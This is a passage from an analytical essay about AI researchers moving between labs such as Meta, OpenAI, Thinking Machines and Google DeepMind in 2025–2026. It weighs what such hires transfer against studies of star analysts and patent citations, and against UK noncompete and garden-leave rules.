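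The best-known and most disputed offer is Meta's to Andrew Tulloch. The Wall Street Journal reported that the package could have reached $1.5 billion over six years, which Meta's spokesperson called "inaccurate and ridiculous". Nobody has disclosed what Tulloch accepted. Less than a year later, in September 2026, he was leaving again, reportedly for Anthropic, though neither company has confirmed it. TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving* relays a Semafor report that he waited until Meta had launched its Muse agent. There are few other reported cases of a researcher timing an exit to follow a release.

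Weng gave a different reason, saying that stress and illness had made the job unsustainable. News came within days that Weng was rejoining OpenAI to work on using AI models to build better ones, TNW's *She left the AI race over her health* reported.

### An unproven allegation

Accounts of Zoph's exit conflict. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's product side, wrote in a memo to staff that Zoph told Murati on a Monday that he might leave, and that Murati dismissed him that Wednesday, 14 January 2026. About an hour after Murati announced Zoph's departure, Simo announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is Tearing Apart His Former Colleagues Startup*. Simo said the hiring had been under way for several weeks.

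Unnamed sources told Wired that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors. Wired's follow-up, *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*, reported only that Thinking Machines had raised concerns internally about whether he had done so. In her memo, Simo acknowledged reports that Thinking Machines had dismissed Zoph for unethical conduct and said OpenAI did not share those concerns. Zoph did not respond to Wired. In a statement to The Wall Street Journal, quoted in The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, he said that Thinking Machines had never cited performance or unethical conduct as a reason for dismissing him, and that any suggestion otherwise was "false and defamatory". He did not specifically mention confidential information in that statement.

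The claim is unproven, and both companies had an interest in how it was reported, because Thinking Machines had just lost its chief technology officer to a rival and OpenAI had just hired the person under suspicion. No report specifies what the information was. "Confidential" could describe salaries or a fundraising plan as easily as a training method, so the episode is not evidence that training knowledge spread.

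### What returning staff bring back

Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz took OpenAI's methods to Thinking Machines, and when they came back they could tell OpenAI what Thinking Machines had tried. Tinker coordinates training across many machines and recovers from failures, according to Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, so its builders had been solving problems that OpenAI also has. Returning staff also know who at the other lab is good and who is unhappy, which helps with further poaching.

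Returning employees become useful sooner than new ones because they already know some of the people and systems. Zoph returned to OpenAI nearly sixteen months after announcing the original departure in September 2024. Amodei estimates that the cost of a given level of model intelligence falls by a factor of four each year, which implies a roughly sixfold drop over that period. But much of what Zoph remembered of OpenAI's training recipes would have been out of date by then.

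The knowledge may also not have reached the people who could use it. The three returning researchers reported to Simo's product organisation, outside the research division. Zoph led sales of AI to businesses and left again in June 2026 after five months, according to TIC's en la Web's *Barret Zoph se va otra vez de OpenAI* (2026). The former OpenAI researcher quoted by Kahn and Goldman suggested that Simo was trying to damage Thinking Machines' fundraising, which could benefit OpenAI even if it learned nothing from the people it hired.

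When Google hired Zoph as a vice president of research in August 2026, a spokesperson said the company looked forward to Zoph bringing expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training to the Gemini team. Zoph had worked at Google Brain from 2016 to 2022, and in four years had gone from Google to OpenAI, to Thinking Machines, back to OpenAI and back to Google. Each move gave the new employer someone who had worked inside at least one of the other labs. Nobody has shown that Zoph carried a particular technique from one lab to another, though, and Google's statement is evidence only of what the company hoped to gain.

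### Star analysts who changed banks

No one has measured how well AI researchers perform after changing jobs with or without their colleagues, but a group at Harvard has measured this for stock analysts.

In *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004), Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. The stars were analysts whom professional investors ranked among the best covering each industry in an annual magazine poll. Analysts who change banks usually stay in the same city, cover the same industry and serve the same clients, so if their performance changes, the change of employer is the most likely cause.

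Analysts' performance fell by about 20% on average after a move and had not recovered five years later. The fall was worst for those who went from one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one. Those who moved between similar banks recovered after two years, and those who moved up often did not decline. Analysts hired to start a new business did badly, while those who replaced a departed colleague maintained their performance.

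Analysts who moved with colleagues did much better than those who moved alone. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found no significant short-term or long-term decline in the performance of analysts who moved with colleagues. The colleagues might not explain the whole difference, because people who persuade others to follow them may be unusually good leaders or may negotiate better terms.

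A team that moves together also needs resources at its new firm. When the bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business took 70 people to County NatWest, which was trying to grow in America. Most of the stars among them left within two years because they could not rebuild their business there. Thinking Machines resembles County NatWest more than its funding suggests, since it too hired an experienced group and then struggled to keep it together.

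The analyst findings suggest that knowledge belongs partly to the person and partly to the group. A 20% fall in performance is large for an employer paying millions, but a star who moves alone still keeps most of the old performance. Anthropic's founders had the advantage of moving as a team, but their new company had far fewer resources. Taking three years to match GPT-4 is consistent with both. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz returned together to a richer lab that they already knew, and these conditions are close to the best in the analyst data.

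Model training differs from analysts' work in several ways. An analyst publishes under one name and is ranked individually, while hundreds of people produce a model and nobody can say how much any one of them contributed. The rankings also reflect how responsive analysts are to clients, so moving to a bank with a weaker sales force can lower an analyst's score without any loss of skill. Researchers depend on chips instead and can wait months for a cluster, a delay that analysts don't face. The five-year horizon is also too long, since AI methods change several times in that period and Tulloch stayed at Meta for less than a year.

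The larger difference is that Groysberg and colleagues measured how well the analysts performed after moving, whereas a frontier lab worries about what its competitors learn. An engineer who explained Amodei's "few lines of code" to a new employer and then achieved nothing else would look like a failed hire by the study's measure, even though the employer had learned the code.

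## Meta's recruitment for its superintelligence lab

Meta's hires from Thinking Machines were part of a much larger recruitment campaign. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to rebuild an AI programme that had fallen behind. The new team has since released a series of models, which an independent testing company has scored, so Meta's case is the best available test of whether a company can acquire training knowledge by hiring researchers.

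### Llama 4 and the Scale AI deal

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 after delaying it at least twice because it did poorly on technical tests and in conversation, according to *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (Jackson, 2025). Outside experts then noticed that the version in a popular public ranking differed from the released one, and suspected Meta of tuning its entry to score well. Meta also kept postponing Behemoth, the largest model in the family. Fortune (2025) noted that Meta had no reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before answering, and was behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

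Meta began by paying $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead the new lab. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) says Meta also wanted the best people from Scale's evaluation and safety team. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, the start-up founded by Ilya Sutskever, but was turned down. The start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross, joined Meta anyway, as did the investor Nat Friedman.

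Field (2025) reports in *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* that Scale had supplied OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as well as Meta. A data supplier learns part of its customers' training recipes, because each order shows what a lab wants to train its next model to do. Reuters reported within days of the deal that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop using it. Google presumably thought there was a real risk of its information leaking, though nobody has shown that former Scale staff passed on anything about a customer.

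### Offers and counter-offers

Sam Altman said that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. The Decoder suggested that he may have said this to disrupt Meta's recruiting by making Meta pay more. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta that June, said he had received no such bonus. Later reports described packages of up to $300 million over four years, a figure Meta disputes. But The Decoder reported that Meta's chief technology officer had confirmed that the company made very large offers to top executives.

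An employee usually receives a signing bonus near the start, but most of a four-year package is typically stock that vests over several years, which gives the employee a reason to stay. If $300 million vested evenly over four years, someone who left after one year would give up $225 million. Meta's offers of accelerated vesting, which Fortune reported in 2026, would reduce that loss.

Even the disputed figure is small compared with Meta's other costs. If each of the eleven researchers whom Zuckerberg introduced that June had received $300 million over four years, together they would have cost $825 million a year. Gizmodo reported that Meta expected to spend between $66 billion and $72 billion in 2025, mostly because of data centres and AI hiring. The researchers' pay would have been about 1.2% of that. A team that made Meta's spending on AI even a few per cent more productive would have covered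 its cost.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, responded in a memo to staff, obtained by Wired, that it felt as if someone had broken into their home, and said the company was reworking its pay. In August 2025, The Verge reported that OpenAI was giving special bonuses to about 1,000 research and engineering staff, worth millions of dollars for the most sought-after. In December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped a rule requiring new employees to work for six months before any of their stock vested. The change makes OpenAI more attractive to join, but it also means new employees lose less stock if they leave early. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's head of human resources called Meta's recruiting "desperate" and "unethical".

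Dario Amodei said on the Big Technology podcast that Anthropic would not respond to individual offers from Meta, because paying one person far more than an equally skilled colleague would be unfair. Some researchers turned Meta down for reasons other than pay. Industry staff told Field that people who already had high salaries and secure jobs wanted an employer whose values they shared.

### What the eleven hires had worked on

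On 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff, obtained by Fortune, that named eleven new researchers and listed each person's main work. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a company that makes voice assistants. Gurman and Wagner (2025) reported that four of the OpenAI researchers (Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren) had signed with Meta on the same Friday.

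| Person | Came from | Work listed in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for reasoning; o-series models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o voice mode and o4-mini; led multimodal post-training |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o image generation |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Operator agent |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | GPT-4o, o3 and several smaller models; led a post-training group |
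| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o; led the perception team |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o3; led synthetic data |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Technical lead for Gemini pre-training; reasoning for Gemini 2.5 |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference, meaning the running of finished models |
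| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame | Technical lead for the Maya voice assistant |

Together, the eleven probably knew enough to reconstruct most of OpenAI's post-training as it stood in mid-2025. Six of the seven from OpenAI had worked on its o-series reasoning models, and Rae and Sun had worked on reasoning at Google. According to *Meta hires key OpenAI researcher to work on AI reasoning models* (Zeff, 2025), Bansal had helped start OpenAI's reinforcement learning work alongside Sutskever. Zhao knew how OpenAI made synthetic data (training material written by models). Several had worked on the same models, so they could fill gaps in each other's memories. They also left after OpenAI had released o3 and o4-mini, so they knew which choices had worked.

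The group had less experience with pre-training. The memo credits only Rae with leading it, though Zhao and Lin had worked on large OpenAI models. Rae had also led the DeepMind project that corrected GPT-3's balance between model size and data. The memo credits none of the eleven with cleaning web data or keeping a huge cluster of chips running. But Meta already had people who had done both for Llama, and it could get evaluators from Scale, so it mainly needed to hire for post-training and reasoning, where it had fallen furthest behind.

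The memo may exaggerate what individuals contributed, since Zuckerberg wanted to impress Meta's staff. He calls several people "co-creators" of models that large teams built. A co-creator of GPT-4o might know the whole training recipe or only the part that handles voice.

The memo left out Beyer and the two other researchers from Zurich, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai. All three are known for their work on computer vision, including the Vision Transformer, a widely used design for models that process images. They had recently set up OpenAI's Zurich office, and they left together. The stock analysts who performed best after changing banks had also left with colleagues.

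### Who stayed

Meta gave the name Meta Superintelligence Labs to its whole AI division, which employed thousands of people. Most of the expensive recruits joined one small team within it, the TBD Lab, which trains the largest models. By the end of August 2025, news stories were describing an exodus from Meta's new lab, but most of them confused this team with the whole division.

Meta told Field that only one active member of the TBD Lab, Ethan Knight, had left, after less than a month. Two others counted by the press, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, had never started on the team. Other people left from the wider division, including Chaya Nayak, a product director who went to OpenAI. Gizmodo cited a Business Insider count of at least eight people who had left, some after years at Meta.

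Eight departures would have been very few for the whole division. At Meta's 64% two-year retention rate, about 1.8% of staff leave each month, so a division of 2,000 people would lose about 73 in two months. Reporters weren't trying to count every departure, but the eight they named are not evidence of unusual turnover. A team of 50 would lose about two people over the same period, so the TBD Lab's single departure was also normal.

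There was some real friction within Meta. *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* quoted a Meta spokesperson as saying that some attrition was normal and that most of the people leaving had been there for years. A new team with far higher pay gives longer-serving colleagues a reason to look elsewhere. Meta also froze most hiring in the division that August and split it into four teams, dissolving the group that had worked on its large models.

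It is harder to follow the eleven to the end of 2026. Zuckerberg made Zhao chief scientist of the new lab in July 2025 (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). In July 2026, Kan and colleagues named Zhao, Bansal, Pobar and Rae among Meta's biggest hires and did not mention any of them leaving. They also warned that Meta's prospects would be much worse if it let its top researchers leave, which they probably would not have written if most of the group had already gone. This evidence is indirect and predates the autumn. For the other seven and the three from Zurich, the public record after 2025 is too thin to show who is still at Meta. Public profiles can be out of date, as Pobar's was, so they would not settle the matter.

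Meta continued to recruit, hiring Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung and Zhiqing Sun from OpenAI, along with several founding members of Thinking Machines. In April 2026, three leaders of OpenAI's effort to build data centres agreed to join, according to Bloomberg (*Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms*, 2026). One had quit by July, which Kan and colleagues blamed on the culture of Meta's infrastructure organisation. Luke Metz, who had returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines in January, joined Meta in August (Fried, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, 2026). Two weeks later, Albergotti reported that Andrew Tulloch was leaving (*AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, 2026).

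### The Muse models

The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, just over nine months after Zuckerberg's memo. The Intelligence Index, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the model 52 points, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Muse Spark was the first of its models whose weights Meta did not release.

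Kan and colleagues were less impressed, writing that Muse Spark trailed two Chinese open models released around the same time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. Llama 3 had been the best open model when it came out, so by that standard Meta's position had worsened.

Updates followed quickly. Each version's score at release comes from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The last column of the table shows Artificial Analysis' current scores for the same models.

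| Model | Released | First score | Ahead of it at the time | Score on the later index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 (estimate) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 led with 60 | |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 led with 61 | |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 | 37 |
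| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | 44 | Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 | 44 |

The first scores in the column are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests several times. By July it had lowered Muse Spark's score from 52 to 43, so version 1.1 was an eight-point improvement even though its first score was below 52. Version 1.3's score of 62 is for a variant that only Meta's partners could use, and the public variant scored 61.

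Meta seemed to have almost caught up in September, but the index has since changed again, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* now gives the same model 37, below the median of 44 for comparable models. Raschka describes version 5.0 of the index as covering knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Harder tests can separate models that score close together near the top of easier ones, so Meta may never have been as close as it looked. Or Meta may have tuned its models for the kinds of task in the older tests. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

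The ordinary version of Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 on Artificial Analysis' index in November 2026, 21 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Meta also has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, which may be closer to the lead. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* estimates the original Muse Spark's score at 31, apparently on the same version of the index. If so, Meta gained 13 points in six months. At that pace, it would need almost ten months to reach Fable 5.2's current score, and Anthropic will presumably have released a better model by then.

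### What the hiring bought

Meta makes much better models than it did before the campaign. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (August 2026) put Llama 4 Maverick at 14 and Muse Spark 1.2 at 57 on the same scale. But the whole field had improved in the 16 months before that. Qwen3.6 27B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 38, which is 24 points more than Maverick. An ordinary competitor with a modest model could therefore have gained more than half as many points as Meta did, so the hires can't account for all of Meta's 43-point gain.

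The best evidence that the recruits brought useful knowledge is the kind of model Meta built. Meta had no reasoning model when they arrived, and nine months later it had Muse Spark, which also handled images and speech. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, found that Muse Spark led some health and multimodal benchmarks but fell short in coding and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools. Bi, Chang, Yu and the three Zurich researchers had all specialised in images, sound or video. This match suggests that their knowledge helped, though Meta had already done research on images for many years.

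Meta might have built a reasoning model without the researchers it recruited. DeepSeek had published a method for training one in January 2025, and other Chinese labs matched or beat Muse Spark without an American hiring campaign on this scale. Outsiders also cannot inspect the Muse models for signs of borrowed techniques. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta has not disclosed version 1.1's size, architecture, training data or methods.

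Computing power explains less about the first model than it seems to. Meta was already one of the biggest spenders on data centres when Llama 4 disappointed, so a shortage of chips was probably not its main problem. The Chinese labs that beat Muse Spark had much less computing power. Money probably matters more for what came later. Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would have more AI computing power than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. Much of it serves advertising and recommendations, but they conservatively estimate that Meta's training capacity is still comparable with its rivals'.

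Meta also spent money on labour. In late May 2026, it assigned about 3,000 engineers to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, such as fixing a fault in a large program, and the checks that determine whether a model has succeeded. Mercor, a company that sells this kind of work, logged 2.5 million expert hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 people working full time. Meta's in-house operation is therefore more than half that size. The reassignment came after Muse Spark and before its three updates, so it may explain some of their gains. Meta relied partly on its hires for the knowledge of how to use its computing power and task writers, which would not have helped much without it.

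Outdated knowledge among the hires would help explain the weakness in coding. If costs fall as fast as Amodei estimates, a recipe that was current when the eleven left their old employers would have cost nearly three times as much as a current one when Muse Spark came out, and about six times as much when Muse Wonder did. Coding agents changed especially fast. Kan and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that a good practice task for coding now involves a model directing several others, and that no such tasks existed seven months earlier. The researchers who moved in June 2025 had left their old labs before that change.

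Old knowledge was still valuable to Meta because Meta was far behind. A recipe from mid-2025 could take it from having no reasoning model to having a respectable one, but would not include what OpenAI and Anthropic discovered afterwards. In July 2026, Kan and colleagues judged version 1.1 to be about as good for general agentic work as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had been selling since at least April. Meta was therefore at least three months behind at that point. Later recruits such as Metz bring newer knowledge, which may be one reason Meta has kept hiring.

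The most likely explanation is that the people Meta hired in 2025 helped it catch up with methods its rivals already used, and that computing power and data produced much of the improvement during 2026. The size of each contribution is unknown because Meta hired the researchers, expanded its data centres and reorganised its staff within a single year, and no comparable company made only one of those changes.

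### What patents show about learning by hiring

Innovation researchers can trace knowledge through patents, which name their inventors and cite the earlier inventions they build on. If a company's patents cite an engineer's earlier work more often after it hires that engineer, the company has probably learned something from the hire. Meta's critics and admirers don't have this way of tracing what the company learns from its recruits.

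Song, Almeida and Wu used patents in *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003) to study engineers who moved from American firms to firms in other countries. A hire was more likely to be followed by a transfer of knowledge when the new employer was less tied to its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was further from what the employer already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the employer's core field. Moves within a country and moves abroad spread knowledge about equally well.

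Meta fit the condition about past technology better in 2025 than it would have a year earlier, because it was less attached to its own methods. A firm attached to its methods tends to use a new engineer to extend them. After Llama 4's failure, Meta gave the new hires their own team, redesigned the architecture and broke up the group responsible for its earlier models. It also gave up its policy of releasing the weights of its best models.

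Meta's case partly fits the patent results on expertise. Reasoning models were new to Meta, so Bansal and Ren knew things that its existing staff did not, but Meta was already familiar with pre-training from several generations of Llama. The patent results suggest that Meta would learn more from an expert in reinforcement learning than from another expert in pre-training, and the mix of the eleven hires is consistent with that.

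Meta clearly fails the condition about working outside the core field, since the TBD Lab builds the models on which the company's whole AI strategy depends. But the reason for that condition may not apply. In a firm's core field, established experts have their own ways of working and enough influence to resist a newcomer's. Zuckerberg put the newcomers in charge and made one of them chief scientist, so they had less need to persuade anyone. Giving them this authority may also have caused the resentment and departures among longer-serving staff.

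Much of the benefit of recruiting people may depend on keeping them. In *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), Singh and Agrawal compared citations to inventors' earlier patents before and after the inventors changed employers, using similar patents as a control. The new employer's use of a recruit's earlier inventions rose by about 219% on average. Almost half of that increase came from recruits building on their own ideas, and their share stayed high for years. Colleagues also learned from the recruits, but more slowly than the total increase suggests.

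Patents are an imperfect guide to AI labs because they make inventions public, while a training recipe is valuable mainly as a secret. Patent citations also can't record a warning that a method fails at scale. AI researchers change jobs more often than inventors had to for these studies to trace their moves. If Meta's recruits account for a similar share of the company's use of their ideas, much of the knowledge Meta bought will leave with them unless their colleagues learn it first.

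## Google DeepMind's losses and the use of noncompetes

Two of the eleven researchers Meta introduced in June 2025 came from Google DeepMind. All three technical leaders of Gemini, DeepMind's most important project, left between June and August 2026, one of them for OpenAI. Google can legally delay some of these moves because many DeepMind staff work in London, where employers can use noncompetes to make people wait before joining a competitor. Employers cannot do this in California, where most staff at rival labs work.

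### Who left in the summer of 2026

The table lists the best-known departures. The last column is inferred from their roles as reported in the press, since nobody has disclosed what any of them knew.

| Person | Went to | Work at Google | Current knowledge of training language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer | OpenAI, June | Co-led Gemini | Very likely, at every stage |
| John Jumper | Anthropic, June | AlphaFold, later AI coding | Likely, for coding |
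| Jonas Adler | Anthropic, June | AlphaFold, later AI coding | Likely, for coding |
| Alexander Pritzel | Anthropic, June | AlphaFold, later pre-training | Very likely |
| Jeff Dean | Discovery Loop, August | Chief scientist, co-led Gemini | Likely, as an overview |
| Oriol Vinyals | Discovery Loop, August | Co-led Gemini | Likely, as an overview |
| Sanjay Ghemawat | Discovery Loop, August | Computing infrastructure | Unclear |
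| Quoc Le | Discovery Loop, August | AI research | Unclear |

Shazeer had the most to tell a rival. He helped invent the transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license his start-up's technology and hire him back (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*). He then jointly ran Gemini's development with Dean and Vinyals. Asianet Newsable's *Did Google's AI ambitions take a hit twice in a week* reported that he will oversee research on model architecture at OpenAI. He left while Google was struggling to finish Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had promised for June and still had not released in early August. He therefore probably knew what had gone wrong with the model.

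Jumper probably took a fair amount of knowledge about language models to Anthropic, although most headlines described him as the Nobel laureate behind AlphaFold, the protein system. Outlook Business' *Google DeepMind loses Nobel winner John Jumper to Anthropic* called him a key member of the team developing Google's coding AI. Kahn thinks Anthropic hired him to expand its work in biology. If so, it may never make much use of what he knows about coding.

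The AlphaFold label is even more misleading for Adler and Pritzel, the two colleagues who followed him. Adler worked on AI coding and Pritzel on pre-training, according to The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026). A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the transfers out of the AlphaFold team had happened more than a year earlier (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*). Both men therefore probably had time to learn how Google trains language models.

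Of the three, Pritzel probably has the most useful knowledge. Anthropic was already ahead of Google in coding, so Adler and Jumper could mostly tell their new colleagues about approaches that hadn't worked well at Google. None of the reports attributes the delay to Gemini's pre-training, and Anthropic trains some of its own models on Google's chips, so Pritzel's experience should carry over well.

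The four who left in August founded Discovery Loop, a start-up that will research machine learning, science and engineering. Cai reports in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* that Google invested in the start-up and supplies its computing power. Google therefore has less to fear from it than from OpenAI. Dean and Vinyals may also have known less about recent training decisions than their titles suggest. Cai reports in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that another executive, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had taken over model development more than a year earlier and that some other leaders had lost influence.

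Google told Business Insider that a handful of departures would not change its overall trajectory (*The AI talent wars are heating up again*, 2026), but its shares fell 5% on the first day of trading after Shazeer and Jumper announced their moves. Axios notes that the most sought-after researchers can also recruit other scientists. News of Adler's and Pritzel's plans came within a week of Jumper's announcement, though the three may have decided together.

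### Where the other leavers went

Nolan reported, using Zeki's data, that 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the twelve months to August 2026 joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. Together, these three direct rivals hired 60% of those who left. Zeki excludes managers and executives, so these figures probably leave out Shazeer and Dean.

Zeki classed 19.2% of the leavers as specialists in large language models and multimodal systems. If these specialists joined the three rivals at the same rate as the other leavers, about one leaver in nine was a specialist who went to one of those rivals. The true share may be higher, because rivals compete hardest for them.

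DeepMind ended the year with more people in this speciality than it had at the start, although Nolan's article describes a net loss. The article compares percentages: 19% of leavers had the speciality, against 15.6% of joiners. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, so for every 100 leavers it lost 19 specialists and gained about 31. The newcomers don't replace what the leavers knew about Gemini, however, and rivals now employ people who have that knowledge.

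### Noncompetes and paid leave in London

English employment contracts can delay a move to a rival in two ways. A noncompete bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set time after the job ends. Garden leave applies before the job ends, during the notice period. The employer keeps paying the employee's salary but tells them to stay at home, and they cannot start another job until the notice runs out.

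In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind used noncompetes, with waits of six months for some staff working on Gemini and up to a year for some senior researchers. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote on X that DeepMind staff contacted him in despair every week to ask how they could escape, and he urged people not to sign such contracts. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes a former employee who asked who would hire somebody who could not start for a year, adding "That's forever in AI." Google replied that its contracts matched market standards and that it used noncompetes selectively because the work was sensitive.

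Jumper may be the most prominent person to serve such a wait. One unnamed source told Business Insider that he has a year of garden leave, which would keep him from joining Anthropic until about June 2027. Jumper said only that he would take some time to recharge before starting (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Adler and Pritzel also worked in London, but the press hasn't reported whether they have to wait. It also hasn't reported a wait for Shazeer, who worked in California.

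English courts presume that a noncompete is unenforceable. The employer has to show that the clause protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, length and geographical area, as Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* explains. A lab could easily argue that an unreleased model is a legitimate interest, but it would find it harder to justify a twelve-month noncompete for a junior engineer. Few cases reach court, because most employees would rather wait out the clause than risk a lawsuit against Google. The British government worries that people may obey clauses that no court would uphold.

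About five million employees in Great Britain have a noncompete, typically lasting around six months (Boys & Maughan, *Government Seeks Views on Reform of Non-Compete Clauses*). In May 2023 the previous government proposed capping them at three months, but it did not legislate before the 2024 election (Blake Morgan, *Non-compete clauses in employment contracts under review*). The present government returned to the question in November 2025 with the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*. One option was again a three-month cap, though the government also asked about limits of one, six and twelve months (Mondaq, *UK Government working paper options to reform noncompete clauses in employment contracts*). Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, supported reform, arguing that economic growth depends on people being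 able to change jobs.

AI companies joined the campaign in September 2026, when Inherent Labs, a start-up founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter in which 20 founders called for an end to noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on 9 October, saying that some companies had gone "too far", according to James (2026), in *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*. Сизов (2026), in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*, described a plan to abolish noncompetes, while the law firm Littler's *UK Government Promises Reform of Non-Compete Clauses* described a plan to restrict them. Ingham (2026), in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*, reported that finance and consulting groups asked for reform instead of abolition.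 The Budget later that month did little to settle whether noncompetes would be abolished or restricted, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

Even an outright ban on noncompetes might change little at DeepMind. Jumper's reported wait is garden leave, during which he is still an employee, so a law about what people may do after their jobs end would not shorten it. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, predicts that firms will use more garden leave. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will also look at long notice periods, which may matter more for frontier labs than its promise on noncompetes. During garden leave the employer pays a full salary for no work, which Google can easily afford for a senior researcher but a start-up usually cannot.

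### What happens where employers cannot make people wait

California has refused to enforce almost all noncompetes since 1872. Its courts also reject the argument, accepted in some other states, that a new job would inevitably lead the employee to disclose the old employer's secrets. An engineer can therefore resign from Google in Mountain View and start at OpenAI the next working day.

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Every firm would like to keep its own engineers while hiring everyone else's. Where courts enforce noncompetes, as they did in Massachusetts, firms can hold on to their engineers, and ideas spread slowly. California prevents every firm from doing this, so each loses some secrets but gains from its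 neighbours'. Gilson thought the region came out ahead.

Gilson compared two places that differed in many other ways, including industry and business culture. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) made a larger comparison using monthly survey data on college-educated men in the computer industry. Those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40% more often than the sample average. Mobility was similarly high in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law plays a part. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

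Michigan provides something closer to an experiment, because it banned noncompetes from 1905 until a 1985 competition law repealed the ban, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers in Michigan and in states that still did not enforce noncompetes, before and after the repeal. Inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change jobs, relative to those in the other states. The effect was larger for inventors with narrow technical specialities and for those whose skills were most useful to their existing employer.

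An 8% reduction would make little difference to a training team. At SignalFire's rate, a DeepMind team of 300 would lose 18 people in six months, and the reduction would keep one or two of them. But the Michigan figure is an average across all inventors, many of whom had probably never signed a noncompete. If only half had, the effect on those who had signed would be about 16%. AI researchers are also more specialised than most inventors, which should increase the effect, but rivals offer them far more money to leave than Michigan's carmakers offered engineers.

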